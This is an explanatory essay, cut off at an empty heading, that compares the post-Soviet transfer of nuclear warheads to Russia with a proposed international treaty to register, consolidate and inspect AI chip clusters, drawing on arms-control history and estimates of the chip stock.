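# How consolidating AI chips would differ from consolidating Soviet warheads after 1991

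## What was done with the warheads and what is proposed for the chips

In arms control, consolidation means bringing dangerous items together in a limited number of known places, where guards can protect them and inspectors can count them. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, thousands of its nuclear warheads were in newly independent Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Russia had moved all of them to its own territory by November 1996. Some AI researchers now want governments to do something comparable with AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Governments would declare every sizeable group of chips to an international body and open the buildings that house them to inspection.

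Every warhead crossed a border into Russia, which became the sole custodian, physically holding the warheads and answering for them. Large collections of chips would instead mostly stay where they are, with the same owner, and inspectors would visit them there.

### How many warheads there were

Strategic warheads arm missiles and bombers that can reach another continent. Tactical warheads are meant for shorter ranges, on or near a battlefield, and the Soviet forces had them as artillery shells, mines, torpedoes, anti-aircraft missiles and aircraft bombs. American officials had a declared inventory of the strategic weapons because the two sides had exchanged data in September 1990 while negotiating START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991. There was no such inventory of tactical weapons. On television on December 15, 1991, US Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney could give only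 a rough figure of 25,000 to 30,000 weapons for the whole Soviet stockpile. He said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of it, they could still lose control of as many as 250 weapons. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* reprints his remarks.

More than two thirds of the stockpile was in Russia. The rest gave Ukraine the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world and Kazakhstan the fourth-largest (Budjeryn 2022, *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*). Estimates for the end of 1991 follow.

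| Republic | Strategic warheads | Tactical warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,514 to 1,984 | about 2,000 to 2,600 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,360 to 1,462 | none, or almost none |
| Belarus | 54 to 225 | just over 100 to 725 |
| All three | 2,928 to 3,671 | about 2,600 to more than 4,000 |

The strategic ranges come from five counts that Handler (1999) compared in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*. The counts differ mainly in how they treat bombers. In four of the five, Ukraine has 1,240 missile warheads (130 missiles with six each and 46 with ten) and Kazakhstan has 1,040 (104 missiles with ten each). Under the START I rules, a bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as eight warheads, whatever it could carry. Under the rules of START II, the follow-up treaty, a Bear-H bomber counted as 6 or 16 depending on the model, and a Blackjack as 12.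 Using the START II rules and adding the ten extra bombers that reached Ukraine after the 1990 data exchange raises Ukraine's bomber warheads from 274 to 580. Belarus received 27 more single-warhead missiles in the same period, which raises its total from 54 to 81. The highest count, from a 1996 Pentagon briefing, gives Belarus 225, perhaps because it includes spare warheads in storage.

Even the missile figures come from the treaty's attribution rules rather than from counting warheads. In February 1995 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that 632 warheads had left Kazakhstan and 266 remained, a total of 898, well short of the 1,040 attributed under the treaty. Handler suggests that some missiles carried fewer than the ten warheads the treaty assigned to them, or that some warheads had left before the Soviet Union collapsed.

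The sources disagree more about tactical weapons. Budjeryn puts some 2,600 in Ukraine, Norris's January 1992 estimate in *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* works out at 2,275, and a Russian general put the number at about 2,000 in 1996. A Russian newspaper report from March 1992 implies more than 5,500, far above the other figures. The spread is worse for Belarus, where Budjeryn gives more than 100, Handler 275 to 419, and Norris 725. Handler subtracted the strategic warheads from the total of more than 500 that the White House said Belarus had held.

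The estimates differ because Soviet officers, like their American counterparts, would neither confirm nor deny where tactical weapons were, and because the weapons were being moved. Norris thought that some were probably in transit from Ukraine and Belarus every day as he wrote, so estimates for December and January describe different stocks.

The total for the three republics was about 6,000 warheads. The White House said in November 1996 that over 6,000 had left them in five years, and the Pentagon's figures of March 1997 (3,300 strategic and roughly 2,600 tactical) add up to 5,900. The Pentagon had earlier given a figure of more than 4,000 tactical warheads, which would raise the total above 7,000. The figure of 3,429 in the title of the National Security Archive page falls within the range for strategic warheads alone, so it probably excludes tactical ones.

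### From Alma-Ata to the last missiles

The Soviet military began pulling back its tactical weapons before the state collapsed. According to its officers, the last had left the Caucasus before the summer of 1990, and those in Eastern Europe were gone by the summer of 1991. On September 27, 1991, US President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical weapons from the field, and on October 5 Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev responded with matching steps. In Budjeryn's view, this exchange also gave the Soviet military political backing to continue emptying depots in republics that were breaking away and might have objected.

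Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed an agreement on nuclear weapons in Alma-Ata (now Almaty) on December 21, 1991. Under its terms, as set out in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995), all tactical weapons would go to Russia for dismantling by July 1, 1992. Ukraine and Belarus, but not Kazakhstan, also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. Nine days later in Minsk, Ukraine promised to be free of all nuclear weapons by the end of 1994.

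The tactical weapons left ahead of schedule, despite a halt in shipments. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, reported on February 6, 1992 that half of those in his country had gone. On February 23 he stopped the shipments because he had no assurance that Russia was dismantling the weapons. He and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, settled the matter on April 16 with a protocol on supervising the destruction, and the last tactical warheads crossed into Russia on the night of May 5. Handler cites a claim by the historian Mitchell Reiss that Russia had quietly resumed shipments in late March. By that account, Ukraine had so little ability to monitor the depots that it learned they were empty only when Russia announced it.

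Strategic warheads took four and a half years longer. On May 23, 1992, in Lisbon, the United States and the four republics signed a protocol that made all of them parties to START I. The protocol also required Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to join the NPT "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, their leaders promised to remove all nuclear weapons within seven years of START I's entry into force. This deadline allowed delay, because Russia refused to bring START I into force until all three had joined the NPT, and Ukraine wanted security guarantees and compensation first. During 1993 Ukraine took some missiles out of service but kept the warheads, apart from two defective ones that went to Russia for repair.

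The deadlock ended on January 14, 1994, when the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months in return for reactor fuel. In confidential letters, Kravchuk also accepted a schedule for sending all the warheads in Ukraine within three years. The first train left in early March, carrying about 60 warheads.

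On December 5, 1994, Ukraine joined the NPT. At a summit the same day, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, which gave Ukraine assurances about its independence and borders, and parallel documents for Kazakhstan and Belarus. START I could then enter into force. By December 1995, according to Ukrainian officials, about 1,410 strategic warheads had gone to Russia, and on June 1, 1996, Ukraine announced that none remained. The missiles stayed in Ukraine to be dismantled.

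Kazakhstan was quicker. Its parliament approved the NPT in December 1993, it settled terms with Russia in March 1994, and Russian officers reported that the last warhead had left on April 24, 1995. Belarus had the fewest strategic weapons but finished last. Its missiles traveled on trucks, so Russia could remove the missiles, launchers and warheads together and return them to service. The first nine missiles left in July 1993. In July 1995 a new president, Alexander Lukashenko, halted the withdrawal with 18 missiles still in the country, and Russia removed the last of them in the final week of November 1996.

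### What an AI chip is, and why training takes thousands

To train an AI model, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's answers improve. Researchers measure the total computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built mainly for this work, and it is fast because it does many simple calculations at once. The usual standard for comparison is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a unit that lets people add up chips of different makes.

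Even at that speed, one chip is far too slow to train a large model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the front of the field in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If an H100 sustains about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an optimistic but realistic rate that assumes lower precision, that training run would take one chip about 96 years and two thousand chips two and a half weeks. By 2025 about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to occupy a thousand H100s for nearly four months. The chips in a training run must also exchange results constantly, so developers install them together in data centers and join them with very fast connections. The locations of large groups of chips therefore show roughly where someone could train a leading model.

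### Article V of the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) builds on this with a draft treaty. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections.

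Article V, "Chip Consolidation", is the part that resembles the warhead transfer. Its key term is the covered chip cluster, a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are joined by fast enough connections, or work on a task together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

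The threshold of 16 chips is based on the training limits. On the assumptions above, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Someone with an undeclared set just under the threshold could carry out a small training run unobserved, but would need far longer for a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues also want to leave hobbyists alone, and they concede that clusters become harder to find as the threshold falls. They expect that even a threshold of 16 will be hard to enforce and that it might still have to drop, perhaps to eight.

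Article V would give each government 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster on its territory. By the same deadline, the government would submit to the Technical Body a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The buildings would have to be open to physical inspection and few enough for inspectors to cover, and the Technical Body could order a government to concentrate its chips further. Smaller sets of chips could stay outside these buildings, provided that nobody combined them, networked them into a covered cluster or rotated them between sites to escape monitoring.

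After that, a government would have to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Inspectors could come and watch. In an emergency, the government could move the chips first and report as soon as practicable. A broken or surplus chip would still count as a working one until the Technical Body had certified its destruction, so that a government could not write off chips on paper and keep them. Owners could not salvage or resell parts from such a chip without permission.

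"Consolidation" is a slightly misleading word for the chip proposal. Large data centers, including those of the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest fleets, would keep their chips, sites and private owners, and would accept monitoring. Only smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, and their owners would go on using them over the network, as customers of cloud companies already do. An owner could therefore give up custody of a chip but keep operational control, the practical ability to use it. No republic had operational control of its warheads after they left by train. The online version of the treaty at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the same danger, also divides chips into those that stay and those that move, though it gives the monitoring body another name.

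Most of the chips would stay where they are, but declaring the sites gives inspectors known places to visit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet monitor chips securely from a distance, because the security features in current chips are too limited. Inspectors therefore need to be on site to verify chip use, meaning what kind of work a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues also want the chips' locations known so that others could more easily disable them if a government broke the agreement and raced to build superintelligence. The version at If Anyone Builds It uses the word "destroy" instead of "disable".

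The 120-day deadline looks tight. Scher and colleagues think that governments could locate the large data centers within days or weeks, but they admit that centralizing the chips could take longer because it may require building more space. Russia had the same problem in 1992, when a general in charge of nuclear storage said that every site was full. Russia took 137 days from the Alma-Ata agreement to bring in the tactical warheads, even though a single military organization already guarded them and had begun shipping them before the agreement was signed. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, with ten days for data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another thirty for those above 10,000, and later stages for smaller ones, but they note that it would leave more time to hide chips.

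Because the register and the consolidation are due on the same day, a government could file its first register after it had finished moving its chips. Article V has inspectors verify inventories during the process, and the Technical Body may ask for records of who held the chips in transit. But the article does not require a baseline declaration, a checked inventory made before anything moves, against which later counts can be compared. The Soviet case suggests that later counts may be hard to check without one. American officials could compare the strategic removals with the figures declared in 1990, but they had no such figures for the tactical weapons, and published estimates for Belarus still differ by a factor of about seven.

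No agreement of this kind exists. Scher and colleagues say the political will for one is missing, and MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft in one step. It imagines the United States and China first jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each begins to track the chips on its own territory. Later they would warn each other of major training runs, and then negotiate verifiable limits on training while testing verification methods together.

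The drafters took much of their material from arms control. For Article V, they cite the ship inventories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the data exchanges and inspections of START I, and the declared sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They do not cite the removal of warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus for that article, so the comparison between the two is an inference, not their claim. For another article, on restricting AI research, they do cite a precedent from after the Soviet collapse, a center that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work.

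## Three views of what nuclear history can teach about AI chips

Researchers disagree about how far nuclear history is a guide to controlling AI chips. Some treat it as a working model, reasoning that governments have counted dangerous things and inspected one another's sites for decades and could do the same with chips. Others think chips are so unlike bombs and uranium that the model will mislead anyone who follows it. A third group accepts most of the differences but still finds the history useful. Nearly all of this writing concerns arms treaties and inspections in general, not the post-Soviet warheads.

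### Nuclear practice as a usable model

The most detailed argument for the model is about verification, which means checking that governments keep their promises. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined three kinds of nuclear agreement. Under nonproliferation treaties, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Under arms limitation treaties such as START I, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) capped their own forces and monitored each other, at first by satellite and later also through inspections. Test bans rely mostly on sensors that detect explosions from far away.

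In each family, the strongest system that governments put into wide use has had no known major failure, but weaker systems have failed. The IAEA's inspections originally concentrated on the sites a country declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Iraq ran its weapons program in buildings next to declared sites, and the world learned of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then gave the IAEA more power to look for undeclared sites. Few people think either side of the arms limitation treaties ever tried to keep far more weapons than the treaties allowed, so nobody knows how well the inspections would have caught it.

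Baker then identified three worries that had led governments to resist nuclear inspections and would probably come up again with chips: spying, cost, and the lack of laws and precedents. For each, he looked for a nuclear system that had won acceptance and worked despite facing a problem at least as hard.

Governments would risk spying because they would have to reveal where their data centers are and let inspectors work close to valuable software and data. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, the 2010 successor to START I, the host opened a missile's front end and put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

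By Baker's rough estimate, inspections would cost about as much as those governments already accept for nonproliferation, or less. The estimate assumes that the rules apply only to very large AI projects in data centers and that ordinary consumer chips offer no way around them. Governments built up precedents for nuclear inspections gradually. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

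Baker's conclusion depends on two preparations, which he calls "tall orders". Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways of checking what a chip has done without exposing its user's data, such as a log on the chip that would reveal tampering. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers flexible enough to expand when there is political will. Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, limits his conclusion to verification. Talks could fail for many other reasons, and he thought in 2023 that governments cared too little about AI security to accept expensive inspections.

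He also lists differences. Centrifuges scatter particles when they make weapons-grade uranium, and inspectors can detect those particles from some distance, but chips have no obvious equivalent. Chip inspectors might also have to work out what software is doing, which no nuclear inspector has had to do. Chips look easier in one respect, because far fewer companies and countries are involved in making the best ones than in producing and processing uranium.

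Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare chips with uranium stage by stage. Miners dig up uranium ore, and mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the share of the useful isotope, either a little for power reactors or a great deal to make highly enriched uranium for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls above or below some level of capability. Every stage is slow, difficult and expensive, which gives a government something to monitor.

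Sastry and colleagues point out that the comparison between chips and uranium is inexact, because chips process data, whereas uranium is the material being processed. A single chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant.

Those who see nuclear history as a model mostly want to borrow its record-keeping. Nuclear authorities record who makes nuclear material, where it goes, and how it is used and disposed of, and they back the records with serial numbers, seals and inspections. A similar system could follow each AI chip from the factory to a data center. It might even be easier to run, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restricts nuclear exports, controls goods with both civilian and military uses that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

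Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors they use for uranium. Enriched uranium also has fewer possible uses than a capable AI model. The most serious difference concerns a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A country that obtains the design of a nuclear bomb still needs the material to build it, which has usually been harder to get. Someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training and run the model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. They conclude that developers need strong security and that governments should act before the weights of dangerous models spread. Even so, they regard nuclear governance as a "proof of concept", since few countries have acquired the bomb and no terrorist has used one.

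Scher and colleagues use history more narrowly, to show that governments have accepted similar terms before. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed their proposed limit on training, so developers would have to cut back. The Washington Naval Treaty likewise made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and START I required each side to retire more than four thousand warheads. START I also kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused them with other rockets. For the same reason, Article V asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computer hardware. Their example of continuous monitoring is the IAEA, which has 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. They caution that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a measure, and their reasons for expecting their own measures to work often concern AI itself.

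Other papers draw on the same treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says START may be the closest existing agreement to a limit on advanced AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that START I stationed inspectors at certain sites around the clock to check every vehicle big enough to carry a forbidden item. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI infrastructure is large and visible enough for an international system to concentrate on five to ten companies.

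### Nuclear practice as the wrong model

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison for three reasons: AI has too many uses, nobody can withhold its inputs, and its strategic value is a matter of degree.

Weapons are the use of nuclear fission that matters most in international politics. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and arguments about it usually turn into arguments about weapons. AI, by contrast, has uses in every part of the economy, and even armies will mostly use it for things other than weapons, such as helping officers make decisions. Anyone can download, copy and modify many advanced models. The essay takes seriously the worry that AI could help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction, though it calls the evidence uncertain. It adds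 that a larger supply of physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier to build, yet physics degrees are not regulated as weapons.

The argument about withholding bears most directly on chips. AI Frontiers describes the nonproliferation system as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders need and cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, and chips come closest to it in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. Yet smugglers have reportedly taken Nvidia's best chips into China in large numbers, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let the same hardware do more. If freely available models are good enough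 for most businesses, criminals and armies, governments will have less reason to stockpile the best chips, and controlling those chips will achieve less.

Sastry and colleagues look at the same supply chain and reach the opposite conclusion, that governments can keep people from getting chips. Part of the disagreement is about how long governments can do this. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to weaken controls on computing power, and they hope to use the time gained to prepare defenses. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is closer to the skeptics. It finds that new algorithms, weak enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. Chatham House would still keep limits on computing power as one layer of control among several.

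The remaining objection is about strategy. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so having one at all matters most. AI Frontiers compares AI instead to aircraft carriers, combustion engines and electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform. On this view, AI has no single event comparable to a country's first bomb for a treaty to prevent. The essay allows one possible exception, which is that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. It calls this idea ambiguous and unproven, whereas Scher and colleagues built their treaty around it. They therefore disagree about nuclear history partly because they disagree about where AI is heading.

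The essay recommends bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, rather than an IAEA for AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a different case. They write that arms control works by "count-and-cap", in which the parties declare how many weapons they have, agree on a ceiling and inspect one another. That suits missiles, but they see AI as a contest between industrial bases over computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy. They argue that a ceiling on weapons does not show which side can build faster, and that an inventory would reveal little because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign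 on the same chips. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them, and that they then edited it.

Unlike AI Frontiers, Dodge and Hochberg believe the chokepoints in the chip industry are real. They cite estimates that these could last five to ten years, and they want the United States to use them to deny China advanced chips. But they reject sharing control with a rival. They expect that China would sign an AI treaty and cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, while American law would hold American companies to the rules.

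Baker reads the Soviet record more favorably. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow had extensive verification, and only one accusation of serious secret cheating arose under them. The United States made that accusation, over a Russian missile, 26 years after the relevant treaty took effect. Accusations were more common under treaties with weaker verification. Both accounts could be partly right if Moscow cheated more when it was less likely to be caught.

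### What a poor match can still teach

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, examines how researchers use the comparison and whether that use requires the two technologies to be alike. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for studies in English, then followed up their references. She included studies that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, those that made no recommendations, and proposals to extend existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons. That left 43 studies, including Baker's. These rules probably excluded many short pieces that dismiss the analogy, so the sample is better evidence of how people use it than of how many experts accept it.

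The studies fall into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Many researchers propose something like the IAEA, but most who analyze the idea also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software changes faster and is harder to track than nuclear material. Verification is a problem in much of this work, and several researchers respond by focusing on chips instead of software.

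Hatz's main finding is that researchers use nuclear history in at least three ways that do not require a close match between nuclear weapons and AI. One is to borrow concepts. Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from racing to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project.

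Nuclear history also offers warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's lead. An AI plan that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Differences between the technologies can also be instructive, since they can show in advance that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Finally, the history makes bold ideas easier to discuss. Leading figures of the 1940s seriously considered giving up national control of the most powerful weapon in the world, so a proposal on that scale for AI would have a precedent.

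The past is still not a reliable guide. Hatz notes that there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to see which policies mattered. Researchers also keep changing which part of nuclear history they compare with AI. Early studies tended to look at the 1940s, when physicists first warned about the bomb, while more recent ones look at the NPT, the IAEA and arms control treaties.

No published work seems to apply the warhead consolidation of 1991 to 1996 to AI chips. In Hatz's account of the 43 studies, the closest is Ding (2024), on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. This finding is relevant to inspectors in data centers, but it concerns sharing know-how rather than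 moving weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions the Soviet collapse as part of the history of START.

The gap matters because the usual precedents, START I and IAEA inspections, let countries keep most of what inspectors count, whereas warhead consolidation removed all the warheads from three countries. The objects differ too. If a chip is like a centrifuge, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, then a warhead is more like a finished AI model, and taking away a finished product differs from monitoring the machines that make it. Showing that START is a good or bad precedent for chips therefore doesn't settle what the post-Soviet case can teach.

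### Five questions of fact

Applied to that case, the three views part over five questions, all of which evidence can help to answer.

1. How many items are there, and how easily can inspectors find them? Baker is hopeful about large data centers but unsure whether the number of places to inspect will stay affordable. The smuggling that AI Frontiers describes suggests that some chips would escape any count.

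2. What are the items worth, and who owns them? The more money a chip earns, the harder its owner will resist giving it up or letting inspectors interrupt its work. Commercial worries nearly derailed nuclear inspections as well. Countries without the bomb feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and Baker reports that it was critical to their agreement that the nuclear powers offered to open their own commercial plants.

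3. Can anyone tell harmless uses from dangerous ones? Dodge and Hochberg think not, and Klyman and Piliero are among the critics who stress how much wider AI's civilian uses are than those of nuclear weapons. Baker hopes that records kept on the chips will show the difference.

4. Who would hold the items? Some have proposed an international custodian for chips, instead of leaving them with their owners as Article V would. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to bend any such international arrangement to its own advantage.

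5. Who controls them already? If a few companies or governments can cut off the supply of chips, or stop existing ones from working, an agreement has something to build on. Sastry and colleagues see that kind of leverage in the supply chain today, and AI Frontiers expects it to fade as Chinese companies catch up.

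## How many there are and how easily they are found

At the end of 1991 there were about 6,000 Soviet warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, about 3,400 of them strategic, and none of the three countries was making more. The total fell with each trainload sent to Russia and reached zero in November 1996. An agreement on AI chips would begin with more than 3,000 times as many items, and factories would keep making more while inspectors counted them.

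### A stock that keeps growing

The best public estimates of the chip stock come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and news reports. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity by the end of 2025. Some of that was not yet running, because data centers take time to install what they buy. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if the delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six. The delay would matter to inspectors because uninstalled chips draw no power and give off no heat.

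These figures go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at just over 15 million. The stock tripled during 2025, and in October 2026 Epoch AI found that new capacity, meaning the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, had been doubling every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. At that rate, the 20 million of late 2025 would become about 50 million by the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

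With growth like this, many new chips would be sold during the 120 days that Article V allows for consolidation. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents. If quarterly sales have since grown to 2.5 times that, about 13 million more would be sold in those 120 days, nearly two thirds as many as had been sold by the end of 2025. The MIRI draft has a separate provision for new chips, which would be tracked from the factory.

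Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips can't be left alone even if new ones will soon far outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of chips outside monitoring rather than their share of the world's stock. A hidden group of 200,000 chips can train the same model whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million.

### Physical chips and H100-equivalents

The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million physical chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. This happens to match the number of H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about as powerful as an H100, but individual models vary widely. In Epoch AI's data, one B200, a newer Nvidia chip, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and an older A100 as about 0.3. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy American export rules for China, counts as 0.15. A warehouse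 with 1,000 chips could therefore hold anything from 150 to 2,500 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors would need to know both the number of chips and their total capacity, because they can count and tag only physical chips, while the rules in the draft depend on capacity. An owner could keep six B200s within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but not seven. Going by operations per second alone, an owner could keep more than a hundred H20s. The draft's separate limit on memory would allow far fewer, because an H20 has more memory than an H100.

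Computing capacity is also growing faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter but twice the capacity, about 2 million H100-equivalents. This one product line averaged about 8,700 chips a day, more than the total number of warheads Russia collected from all three republics in five years.

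Warheads could be counted without converting them to a common unit. They differed in power, but the START rules counted each attributed warhead as one, and any strategic warhead could destroy a city. AI chips are counted in H100-equivalents, a rougher unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these from the makers' specifications, which can differ from a chip's real performance. Most of the estimates' 90 percent ranges span about a factor of two, while the highest of the five counts of strategic warheads was only a quarter above the lowest. The chip estimates also leave out smaller makers and most chips from before 2022, and they do not subtract chips that owners have retired.

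Chips do have one advantage over tactical warheads, which is that their sales leave invoices. Outsiders had no inventory of the warheads. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge chips, and a few designers and server companies sell most of them. Scher and colleagues want governments to collect several years of these sales records and compare them with what owners declare. They think even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Huawei is a partial exception, because its chips, about 6 percent of those sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain.

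### What gives a cluster away

Sales records show who bought a chip, but not necessarily where it is now. In an appendix to their draft, Scher and colleagues list eleven methods for finding chips and rate each by the size of cluster it can reveal. The table below gives their ratings for three of these methods when governments check on one another. It also shows how long each cluster would take to reach the draft's limit on training, and how much power its chips would draw at 700 watts each.

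| H100-equivalents | Power drawn by the chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | some use | no use | very useful |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | no use | no use | very useful |
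| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | no use | no use | some use |
| 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | 32 years | no use | no use | no use |

Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide. They cover a lot of ground, have their own electrical substations, and give off waste heat that thermal sensors can detect. The whole building draws about twice as much power as the chips alone. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but that takes a long time and the digging would be visible. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors also visit other heavy users of power, such as aluminum smelters, to check that nobody has converted one into a data center.

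Overhead imagery stops helping below about 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues liken the power draw of one H100 to that of an average American home, so a hundred of them use about as much power as a hundred homes or one office building. Inspections keep their high rating because an inspector in the right room can still recognize a hundred chips, but the inspector first has to know where to look. For small clusters, that information comes from sales records, compulsory declarations, interviews, whistleblowers and informants in the black market.

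Many of these leads work better at home than abroad. A government can order its own companies to declare their chips, pay owners to hand chips over, and send undercover buyers after those who refuse. A foreign government can't run stings in another country, and Scher and colleagues expect it to get less from interviews there. Small clusters are therefore manageable in a country whose government wants to find them, but much harder to find if that government is hiding them.

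The Soviet arsenal had a similar divide, though Scher and colleagues do not draw the parallel. Satellites could photograph missile silos and bomber bases, so American officials had a fair idea of the strategic warheads before anyone moved them. Satellites could detect little of tactical warheads, such as nuclear artillery shells, stored in depots. But a single military organization guarded the tactical warheads and knew where they were, while no organization has a list of every university laboratory and start-up with a hundred AI chips.

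### Smuggled chips

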